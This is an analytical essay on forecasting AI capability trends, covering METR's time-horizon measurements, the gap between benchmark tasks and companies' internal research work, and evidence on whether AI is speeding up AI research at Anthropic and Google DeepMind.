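METR nevertheless expects horizons at higher reliability levels to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends are so alike. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon. To measure one, it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, more than its whole suite had in early 2026. Almost none of them could be faulty, because if 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

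The logistic formula gives a rough estimate of the delay from requiring 99% reliability instead of 50%. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% one, the 99% horizon is about 200 times shorter than the 50% one. That is 7.7 doublings, or 28 months at the current pace. The true figure could be very different, because the logistic curve models unexpected failures on easy tasks poorly. If those failures don't become rarer as models improve, the delay won't stay fixed.

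### Tasks of the same length are not equally hard

Tasks that take an expert about the same time vary a lot in difficulty, so a system with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes may not complete four out of five 25-minute tasks. METR reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

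*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis, defines an 80% horizon in two ways. The "typical" horizon is the length at which a system has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a random task of that length. Suppose a system has an 80% chance on an average one-hour task, 99% on an easy one and 20% on a hard one. Its average over the three is 66%, because an easy task can raise the chance by at most 20 points, while a hard one can lower it by up to 80. The tasks must be shorter for the average to reach 80%, so the marginal horizon is shorter than the typical one. At 50%, the chance can rise as far as it can fall, and the two horizons are the same.

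The reanalysis estimated each task's difficulty separately from its length and found that the marginal 80% horizon was about a tenth as long as the one METR had published. For the best model in the data, it was about six minutes. The author had seen models complete longer tasks in one go and said this sounded rather short, but found it believable because it is hard to get every detail of a request right on the first attempt.

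A METR researcher replied in the comments that METR's figure was already closer to the marginal definition. METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task, including the unusually hard ones, so variation in difficulty already flattens the curve. METR's 80% horizon for what was probably Claude Opus 4.5 was 42 minutes, between the reanalysis's typical figure of 110 minutes and its marginal figure of 5 minutes. The author accepted that calling METR's number "typical" was wrong, but stood by the marginal estimate.

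A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, not ten times shorter. He suspected that the difference came from the tasks with no human times. If an expert guesses that a 20-minute task takes an hour, the task looks surprisingly easy for its length, and a guess that is too low makes a task look surprisingly hard. The reanalysis counted these errors as real variation in difficulty, which lowers the marginal horizon. His own model handled those tasks separately. His objection seems right, because the wrong guesses are errors in the data and wouldn't affect anyone who knew how long the work took. But his higher figure may still be wrong, since he thought that the way he selected his data had raised his estimates somewhat.

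The reanalysis describes the disagreement as a level shift that moves dates by no more than about a year, but its own forecasts show a larger effect if growth is exponential. Switching from the typical to the marginal definition delays month-long tasks from February 2029 to October 2030, and tasks that would take a person 125 years from December 2032 to August 2034. Both delays are 20 months, which is what the delay formula gives for a fixed multiplier. The delay is only 10 to 14 months in the versions where growth speeds up.

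The gap is smaller when measured from METR's published figure instead of the typical one. Reducing the 80% horizon from 42 minutes to 5 removes three doublings, so even if the reanalysis is entirely right, systems reach any given 80% horizon about 11 months later at the current pace.

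## Is the gap between benchmark tasks and real work a fixed factor?

The known errors in METR's measurements are mostly factors of two or less, but the gap between METR's tasks and the work that AI companies give their own systems is much larger. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) calculated that at 80% reliability, time horizons based on benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its researchers' real tasks, and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stays that size, it delays the forecast dates by about a year and a half. Naam thinks it is widening. If he is right, the forecasts have the wrong growth rate, and a fixed delay won't correct them.

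In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR expected all benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same field, but didn't know how large the gap was or whether it was "a constant-factor or rate difference".

### How Naam compared benchmarks with company data

METR stopped adding models to its original chart in May 2026, so Naam estimated horizons for later models from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. ECI scores have no units, so he converted each one into an equivalent METR horizon.

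He then made two comparisons. The first, which gave the figures of 33 and 41, compared each company's internal results with the estimated benchmark horizon of the same model. The second compared those results with the best models available on 1 September 2026, whose 80% horizon he estimated at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

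The larger ratios combine the gap between benchmarks and real work with the gap between the best models anywhere and the ones in the company data. Only the smaller ratios isolate the first gap. The increase from 33 to 133 comes from changing the model, so it is not evidence that the first gap grew.

### What a fixed gap and a widening gap would mean

A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If benchmark and real-work horizons both double every 3.6 months, as in METR's latest trend, the real-work horizon reaches each length 18 months after the benchmark horizon. With Google's factor of 41, the lag is 19 months.

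If the real-work horizon doubles more slowly than the benchmark horizon, the delay depends on the milestone. The table starts from Naam's figures: a real-work horizon of 12 minutes and a benchmark horizon 33 times as long, about 6.6 hours. It assumes the benchmark horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months.

| Doubling time on real work | Gap after one year | Delay for 8-hour tasks | Delay for month-long tasks |
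|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 33-fold | 18 months | 18 months |
| 7.2 months | 105-fold | 3.1 years | 4.4 years |
| 19 months | 215-fold | 8.3 years | 14 years |

Naam's evidence that the gap is widening comes from OpenAI's data for June to October 2026, when the 80% horizon on internal tasks grew much more slowly than METR's trend predicts. But even at METR's pace, the horizon would have grown by a factor of only 2.2 in those four months, slightly more than one doubling. A modest change in the tasks or in how OpenAI estimated their length could hide that much growth.

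### What OpenAI's own figures show

OpenAI published two reports in 2026 on how coding agents affect its research. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) explains that an AI classifier judges whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI groups these tasks by how long a person would probably have taken, and leaves out those with an uncertain outcome. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) brought the results up to October. These are the shares of tasks that agents completed without human intervention, as given in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026):

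| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so at these low success rates, the length of task they could manage more than doubled in seven months. At METR's pace, it would have almost quadrupled.

Placing each group of tasks at its geometric midpoint (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours) and drawing METR's logistic curve through the percentages gives a rough estimate of the horizons, but it depends heavily on whether the curve keeps the same steepness from March to October.

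| Assumption | 50% horizon, March to October | 80% horizon, March to October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate steepness for each month | 51 minutes to 2.2 hours | 13 to 16 minutes | 5 months at 50%, 19 months at 80% |
| Same steepness in both months | 37 minutes to 2.5 hours | 7 to 28 minutes | 3.5 months at both |

The first row supports Naam. The 80% horizon barely moves, and its October value is close to the 12 minutes implied by his ratios. In the second row, the horizon grows as fast on real work as on METR's benchmark, so the gap is fixed. Four percentages are too little data to show which row is right, especially at 80% reliability, which is far above any success rate in the table. On METR's tasks, a shared steepness predicted results better. The shared value that fits OpenAI's figures is also almost the same as the average on METR's benchmark, so success seems to fall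 with task length at a similar rate in both settings.

The 50% horizon is the safer guide, because the October success rate for two-to-four-hour tasks was already close to 50%. This horizon doubled every three and a half to five months, depending on the assumption. Even at the slower rate, the gap at 50% reliability would have grown by a factor of only about 1.5 between March and October.

OpenAI's percentages also depend on which tasks its researchers hand over. The estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen (2026) reported the same contrast in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. If the two kinds of task were equally long, the difference in success rates would correspond to a sixteenfold difference in time horizon.

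OpenAI acknowledged in September that the mix of tasks was changing. Researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which may be harder even when they take a person the same time. That would make progress look slower than it was. But the use of agents for monitoring also grew sharply between January and August, and a larger share of such easy tasks would make progress look faster. To measure the change in ability alone, OpenAI would have to give each new model the same set of old tasks.

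The success rates also count every human intervention against the agent. In the six months to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. Some of those agents might have finished alone if the researcher had waited, as researchers must in METR's test. If researchers step in less as they come to trust the agents, unassisted success will rise even if the models don't improve.

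Google's data support Naam's claim about the size of the gap more than his claim that it is widening, which rests on OpenAI's figures. Google and OpenAI both arrived at around ten minutes using different models and tools, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's classifier is simply too strict. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved.

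### Objections to the comparison

One of the three objections Naam's post takes up is that the ECI may be the wrong measure. Nguyen and Fithian found some support for converting a general ability score into a time horizon. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together. After rescaling, the ability scores they calculated from METR's tasks almost exactly matched METR's published horizons.

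That match holds only for the tasks METR had, the longest of which took people about 30 hours. If a 50% horizon is about five times as long as an 80% one, Naam's 26.7 hours implies a 50% horizon of more than 130 hours, well outside that range. His 33-fold figure is safer because it implies a 50% horizon of about 33 hours, only slightly beyond the longest tasks. But the ECI also draws on many other benchmarks, and a model could score well on those without being equally good at METR's software tasks.

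Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies Naam studied. The evidence for its rapid progress comes mainly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's central estimate, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam called the redactions irresponsible.

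If Anthropic's models are ahead of OpenAI's, that could explain part of the 133-fold figure, which compares OpenAI's internal results with the best models from any company, but not the 33-fold figure, which compares OpenAI's models with themselves. Anthropic's models might also have a smaller gap between benchmarks and real work, but nobody outside the company can tell without comparable internal data.

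The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. Researchers sometimes ask for things that can't be done, or describe them too poorly for anyone to do. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks, but they stay in the company data and can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If more than one task in five is impossible at every length, no agent can reach 80%, so it has no 80% horizon.

Smaller shares of impossible tasks also have a large effect. Suppose an agent's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon when every task is possible. If 10% of tasks are impossible, the agent must succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon falls by a factor of 2.2. The horizon falls by a factor of 5 if 15% are impossible, and by a factor of 32 if 19% are, which would account for almost all of Naam's gap.

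The 50% horizon is much less sensitive to impossible tasks, because the same 19% would shorten it by a factor of only 1.7. In OpenAI's October data, that horizon is roughly two and a half hours, while Naam's estimate for the same models implies about 33 hours on the benchmark, a gap of about 13-fold. Impossible tasks may therefore explain the 33-fold gap at 80% reliability, but they can't explain most of the gap at 50%. If the 13-fold gap is fixed, real work would trail the benchmark by a little over 13 months at METR's current pace.

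### Why the gap could stay the same or grow

Part of the gap probably comes from whose working time is used to measure a task. METR describes its time horizon as closer to the work of a new hire or a remote contractor than to that of a professional who already knows the project. A newcomer may spend most of a day on a change that takes an experienced colleague an hour. If OpenAI's time estimates assume an experienced researcher, the same task counts as longer on METR's scale than on OpenAI's. There is no obvious reason for this difference to grow as models improve.

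METR's original study also found similar growth rates on its messier and tidier tasks. A commenter on *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a 2025 critique of METR's method, thought this proved little because none of METR's tasks were very messy. Another commenter replied that messiness seemed to affect how well a model does at a given moment but not the trend. Both can be right, since the trend may be the same for tidy and slightly messy tasks but different for a company's everyday work.

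The way developers train models is a reason to expect the gap to widen. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a computer can score, and METR's tasks are of this kind. METR wrote in January 2026 that it would essentially have to build more realistic training environments than the AI companies do to create such tasks without overestimating real-world performance. If companies keep adding practice tasks that resemble the benchmark, scores can rise faster than ability in work that can't be scored automatically. Benchmark designers also tend to choose tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two, which favors areas where progress is about to be fast.

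*The “Length” of “Horizons”* also argues that to test a model automatically, someone must already know what a correct solution looks like. In much real work, finding that out is part of what makes the problem hard. The essay allows for exceptions, such as famous open problems in mathematics, whose solutions people can recognize without knowing how to reach them.

Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that require judgment to METR's November 2026 update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff scored these evaluations and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and said the results did not surprise him.

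A success rate of zero can't support a fixed-factor argument because it gives forecasters no ratio to track. If models completed difficult tasks a tenth as often as easier ones, forecasters could track both rates and see whether the ratio changed. When there are no successes, the first useful evaluation could come with the next model or take years. Pessimistic forecasts need the same caution, since a score of zero on one difficult task doesn't show how close the models came.

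### How fast horizons grow in other fields

METR's 2025 comparison is the best evidence on whether horizons in different kinds of work grow in parallel. The researchers took nine existing benchmarks, found or estimated how long the tasks take humans, and inferred each model's horizon from its published scores. For self-driving, they used reports of how far Teslas traveled before the driver had to take over, and counted an hour without a takeover as success at an hour-long task. They warned that the result for any single benchmark was noisy.

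| Field | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | about 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2–6 months |
| Using a computer by sight, or operating websites | 40–100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | on a separate driving measure | about 20 months |

Computer use fits a fixed factor well. METR estimated that models' time horizon on computer use was about 50 times shorter than in the intellectual fields, and that progress was about two years behind. A factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings. With the four-month doubling time of that period, the delay formula gives 23 months, which agrees with the observed lag. In a sample of model failures on one benchmark, more than 75% involved inaccurate mouse clicks.

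Self-driving doesn't fit the pattern, because its horizon grew by about half in a year, while a horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold. The ratio of the second to the first therefore grows more than fivefold each year. This may exaggerate the difference, since the data covered only Tesla, and METR thought Tesla's competitor Waymo was probably far ahead. But growth rates also differed among the intellectual fields. In one mathematics contest, the horizon doubled about every three months, twice as fast as in the slowest fields.

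Horizons grew exponentially or slightly faster in every field. That makes the exponential trend more believable outside software, but it doesn't mean the gaps between fields are constant. Computer use was the only field in the study with very short horizons, and METR didn't know whether other fields like it would catch up or stagnate. Its researchers noted that the most common highly paid jobs in the United States are in management and nursing, which depend mostly on skills the benchmarks don't test.

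For some kinds of work, a time horizon isn't meaningful. On a benchmark of questions about videos, longer videos were hardly more difficult for the models. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, a job's price, which one might expect to rise with the time it takes, didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 model would succeed. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If that holds for most jobs, multiplying METR's horizon by a fixed factor won't produce a forecast for them.

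### Equal multiples can be unequal steps

Even if the ratio between two horizons were constant, converting it into time would still be a problem. The delay formula treats every doubling as an equal step, but in Nguyen and Fithian's analysis, a tenfold jump from 3 minutes was much easier for AI systems than one from 30. METR's standard model can't capture this difference, because it assumes difficulty rises by the same amount each time a task's length doubles.

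They replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve that could rise quickly in some places and slowly in others, but never fall. They fitted it to the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. The curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. When they left groups of tasks out of the fit and predicted the results, the flexible curve did better than the straight line on all twelve measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, where the flat stretch matters most.

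A small improvement in ability can greatly lengthen the horizon on the flat stretch. A system with a 15-minute horizon was only slightly more likely to succeed at tasks of any given length than one with a 4-minute horizon, even though METR's chart puts them almost two doublings apart.

Naam's ratios imply internal horizons of 12 minutes and 9 minutes, both within this range. If real research tasks follow METR's pattern, going from 12 minutes to 30 should take little extra ability. Only the remaining 3.7 doublings, from 30 minutes to 6.6 hours, would take the usual time, so the delay would be closer to 13 months than 18. The same pattern would make slow growth at OpenAI more surprising, because a horizon in the flat range should lengthen unusually fast. But the flat range may be specific to METR's tasks, and nobody has repeated the analysis on a company's internal work.

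The curve is just as uncertain for tasks longer than a day. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why it should stay roughly straight. If difficulty rises steeply between a day and a month, steady progress in ability will produce slower growth in the time horizon, even if the gap to real work stays fixed. If difficulty hardly rises over that range, horizons will jump from days to weeks with little change in what the systems can do.

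## How can a one-off gain be told from faster growth?

When AI models rise above a trend line, growth may have sped up, or a single improvement may have lifted the curve without changing its growth rate. A one-off gain brings every later milestone forward by the same number of months, while faster growth can bring distant milestones forward by years. The two can look the same if the record covers only a year or two.

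### A jump in a short record

Suppose time horizons double every seven months, and a new technique then multiplies them by four at once. In a 24-month record that includes the jump, ordinary growth accounts for 3.4 doublings and the jump adds two. Dividing 24 months by 5.4 doublings gives a doubling time of 4.4 months, although the underlying growth rate never changed. A six-year record contains 10.3 ordinary doublings, so the same jump distorts the estimate less, and the doubling time appears to be 5.9 months.

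Forecasters usually fit a line through all the points instead of comparing the two ends, and this can exaggerate a jump's effect on the estimated growth rate. If the points are evenly spaced and the jump comes halfway through, it adds one and a half times its size to the total rise of a least-squares line, because the low points before it and the high points after it both tilt the line. A jump near either end adds less.

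| Length of record | Apparent doubling time, from the two ends | Apparent doubling time, from a fitted line with the jump halfway |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.2 months | 2.5 months |
| 24 months | 4.4 months | 3.7 months |
| 72 months | 5.9 months | 5.4 months |

A forecaster who believed the figure of 4.4 months would expect a thousandfold rise in 44 months, when it would really take 70.

Real records can be just as ambiguous. Epoch AI looked at models released between 2010 and May 2024 that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. It compared a single exponential with two alternatives, one whose growth rate changes once and one that breaks off and restarts at a different level. Both alternatives fitted much better, with the break in 2018, but which one scored higher depended on two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. The sudden change in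 level scored better when they were included, and the change in growth rate scored slightly better when they were left out. Estimates of growth since 2018 ranged from 3.3-fold to 4.8-fold a year, so a thousandfold rise could take anywhere from 4.4 to 5.7 years.

### What data would separate them

The simplest test is to wait for new models, but that can take a long time. In the example, both explanations give the same horizon at the end of the 24 months. After another year, the horizon would be twice as long under faster growth as under a one-off gain, and the ratio would keep doubling each year. METR's choice of tasks alone can change a measured horizon by a factor of two, so even a year of new models might not settle the matter.

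The difference is easier to see with several models on each side of the suspected jump. After a one-off gain, new models stay a fixed distance above the old trend line on a logarithmic scale. If growth has sped up, that distance keeps increasing. Researchers can also test new models that lack the technique suspected of causing the jump. If those models are still on the old line, the technique probably explains the rise. Whether it can keep producing gains depends on inputs, such as how much compute developers already put into it and how much more they could afford.

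### Compute-equivalent gain

To compare a new technique with a trend, we need to measure both in the same unit. A common one is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to give the same improvement as the technique. If a better prompting method raises a model's test score as much as training it with five times the compute would, the gain is five.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues applied this measure to techniques that developers use after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools, writing better prompts, or choosing the best of several answers. Most of the techniques improved benchmark results by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would have. The additional training typically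 cost less than 1% as much as the original run.

Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a fivefold gain equals 12 to 14 months of growth, and a twentyfold gain equals 22 to 26 months. These gains come from published results, and each applies only to certain tasks. A calculator helps a model with arithmetic but not with translation, so multiplying the gains together would greatly overstate the total.

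Each of these techniques raises the level once, but researchers keep finding new ones, and a steady supply of one-off gains produces steady growth. If they find a fivefold gain every 14 months, the long-run trend already includes those gains, and a forecaster who adds the latest one to the trend counts it twice. A technique lifts the curve above its trend only if its gain is larger than the improvements that would have arrived anyway.

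### DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to have made such a leap in January 2025. Its V3 model came close to the leading American ones, and the company said training it cost less than $6 million. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that V3 was about as cheap as the existing trend implied. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o should by then have cost three to four times less to train than they had. He also thought V3 was weaker than those models, by an amount worth about a factor of two in compute, so he concluded that an eightfold saving would have been normal.

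This conclusion depends on the fourfold figure. A 2020 paper by Amodei's team put algorithmic progress at only 1.68-fold a year. At that rate, with the same allowance for quality, the normal saving would have been 3.4-fold, and an eightfold saving would have been a jump above the trend. Amodei also had an interest in the answer, because he ran a competitor and was arguing for limits on chip exports to China. But later measurements support him. The threefold annual gain from algorithms in Scott Alexander's review implies a normal saving of sixfold, and a year of cheaper chips raises it to about eightfold.

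### Reasoning models

Reasoning models are a harder case. Developers train them with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. Time horizons have grown faster since about then, but forecasters disagree about whether this will last.

The argument that the boost is temporary rests on how little developers were spending on reinforcement learning. In his DeepSeek essay, Amodei wrote that raising the amount from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. Suppose reinforcement learning takes 1% of a company's training compute, and the total grows fourfold a year. If the company also raises that share tenfold a year, compute for reinforcement learning grows 40-fold a year. But within two years it would take up the whole budget, and after that it could grow only as fast as the budget does.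 Progress is faster while the share is rising, and then the curve returns to its old growth rate at a higher level.

*METR Time Horizons* estimates that two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven adds 3.4 doublings, making horizons about ten times as long as they would have been. It considers this gain essentially free, because spending on compute had not grown any faster to pay for it.

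Early evidence supported this view. In August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put that year's doubling time at about 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. The data fitted a one-time jump when OpenAI released o3, followed by nearly ordinary growth. The post forecast a doubling about every 170 days for the next two years. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* saw the same pattern in the 80% horizons, which seemed to return to their old slope after o3, but at a higher level. The evidence from the 80% horizons is weaker than it looks, because a few failures on easy tasks can sharply lower a new model's measured horizon.

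The slowdown has not come so far. At the pace in METR's latest update, one doubling every 3.6 months, horizons would have doubled 9.4 times between January 2024 and November 2026, compared with 4.9 times on the seven-month trend. They would then be about 24 times as long as the old trend predicted, more than double the lasting gain that *METR Time Horizons* expected from the boost. If growth returned to seven-month doublings today, every future milestone would still arrive 32 months earlier than on the old trend.

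This doesn't prove that reinforcement learning has permanently raised the growth rate. The post predicted a full return to the old pace only in 2027, and something else may have started to speed up progress as the first boost faded. One candidate named in the post is AI systems that help develop their successors. The post predicted that these would roughly double the speed of research once horizons reached six months, which on the current trend would happen in early 2028. METR has since reported a speed-up of about that size at Anthropic, more than a year early.

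### Why faster research changes the growth rate

A better training technique improves the models that use it. An AI system that speeds up research makes all later improvements come sooner, so the multiplier ends up in a different part of the formula:

- a one-off doubling gives x(t) = 2 × x0 × 2^(t/D)
- research at twice the speed gives x(t) = x0 × 2^(2t/D)

A one-off doubling multiplies the whole curve by two, while doubling the speed of progress doubles the exponent and so halves the doubling time. If a quantity doubles every seven months, a thousandfold rise takes about 70 months. The one-off doubling cuts that to 63 months, and the faster progress cuts it to 35. For a millionfold rise, the one-off doubling still saves only seven months, while the faster progress saves 70.

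Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the speed of progress takes far more than doubling the speed of researchers. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If the two contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple model where labor and experiments matter equally, the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labor, so tripling it takes nine times as much labor. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimated that doubling the speed of progress takes four to nine times as much labor.

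Even that is enough only at the start, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and researchers then need more and more help to keep up the new pace. Cotra guessed that AI must by now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, close to the staff's own informal estimate of twelve times.

Her argument also implies that a fixed research multiplier raises the growth rate only temporarily. If AI made researchers ten times as productive and its help then stopped growing, progress would gradually slow towards its old rate as ideas became harder to find, leaving a one-off gain. Growth stays faster only if the help keeps increasing, which may happen because better models are also better researchers. Forecasts with shrinking doubling times rely on this feedback.

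### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published the most detailed outside evidence on this question on 5 November 2026. A team equal to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

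METR found that progress on well-specified tasks was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, but was unsure how far the benchmark gains applied to real-world work. AP (2026) reported more broadly that the company was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. Bot Mutiny gives these estimates of growth since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier rate:

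| Basis | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI, main estimate | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1–2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

METR suggests two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's recent growth look faster than it was. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

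A rate of 1.9 means that one year brought almost two years of progress at the old pace. A single jump worth eleven months of progress, on top of a year's growth at that pace, would have produced the same total. Claude Mythos Preview was the obvious candidate for such a jump. It scored 5.8 points above AECI's earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, a lead worth about five months. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later, was only one point above that trend. Mythos may have scored higher because it was a much larger model, in which case the jump might not repeat.

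Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a single step at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress. But he thinks Anthropic's newer internal models rule that out, because including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Results from after the jump are the right evidence for telling a step from faster growth. These results cover only a few months, so they show that progress kept outpacing the old trend but not how long that will last.

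#### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up, though it thought other causes had also mattered in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement.

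Compute for experiments also matters, however. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more of it. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the speed-up. Applying that share to METR's 80% leaves 44% for AI, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

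Part of the speed-up could also be temporary if it came from more compute for experiments. If Anthropic moved chips to research from other uses, it can't keep doing so forever, just as developers can't keep raising the share of training compute that goes to reinforcement learning. But Tadepalli's argument rests on Anthropic's incentives, which are weaker evidence than a record of what it did. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, assumes that compute growth has not sped up.

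On that assumption, Davidson sees the report as evidence against strong versions of the bottleneck view, in which extra labor achieves little without extra compute. He also attributes part of the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning, which made progress easier without more research effort. He moved up his forecast for when AI will automate AI research, but was less sure that progress would then keep accelerating, because compute could still become a bottleneck.

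#### What Anthropic redacted

METR explains that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and that Anthropic said the removed material could speed up other developers. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which would have helped outsiders judge whether the faster pace can last. METR acknowledged that readers have to trust its judgment more than would be ideal.

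Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities work. METR disclosed a possible conflict of interest, as a member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to report how much of its research AI performs and how it allocates compute. If it published both regularly over several years, outsiders could see whether the speed-up followed growing help from AI or a temporary shift of compute into research.

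Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic had already met the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic agreed, but based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

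### Google DeepMind's account

Google DeepMind's October report on Gemini 4 Argon, by contrast, found no significant acceleration of the company's own research. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index rose at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

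If that explanation is right, Argon's extra score is a one-off gain unless compute and investment keep growing faster than before. But a single model above the trend line could reflect either a one-off gain or faster growth, and we can't tell which until we see its successors' scores.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, sounded less cautious on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article also links it to the lab's faster releases.

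His remarks don't necessarily contradict the October report. AI can do a large share of the research while the growth rate stays the same, because ideas get harder to find, so a lab needs more research effort to keep the same pace. He also gave no growth rate, and release frequency is a poor measure of it. A lab that releases models twice as often on an unchanged trend makes half as much progress with each release.

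The difference between Google DeepMind and Anthropic may be real, since their models differ and they may use them differently in research. The two companies also measured progress with different indexes. METR's estimate for Anthropic fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, so the choice of models and benchmarks could explain part of the difference.

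## What if the growth rate is wrong or changes?

The delay formula assumes that the doubling time is known. For AI time horizons, forecasters must choose between seven months, which fits METR's record since 2019, and the 3.6 months in its latest update. If they choose wrongly, the error in the forecast date grows with the distance to the milestone.

### How the error adds up

If a quantity has a doubling time of D, a milestone N doublings away arrives after N × D. If the true doubling time is longer than forecast by e, the milestone arrives N × e late. An error of a factor of k in the level shifts the arrival date by D × log2(k), however large N is.

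A milestone 100 times today's value is 6.6 doublings away. It arrives in 24 months if the quantity doubles every 3.6 months and in 47 months if it doubles every seven. Choosing the wrong rate therefore shifts the forecast by about 23 months, nearly twice as much as a tenfold error in the level does at the faster rate.

| Milestone, as a multiple of today's value | Arrival at 3.6 months per doubling | Arrival at 7 months | Error from the wrong rate | Error from a tenfold mistake in the level |
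|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 months | 23 months | 11 months | 12 months |
| 100 | 24 months | 47 months | 23 months | 12 months |
| 1,000 | 36 months | 70 months | 34 months | 12 months |
| 1,000,000 | 72 months | 140 months | 68 months | 12 months |

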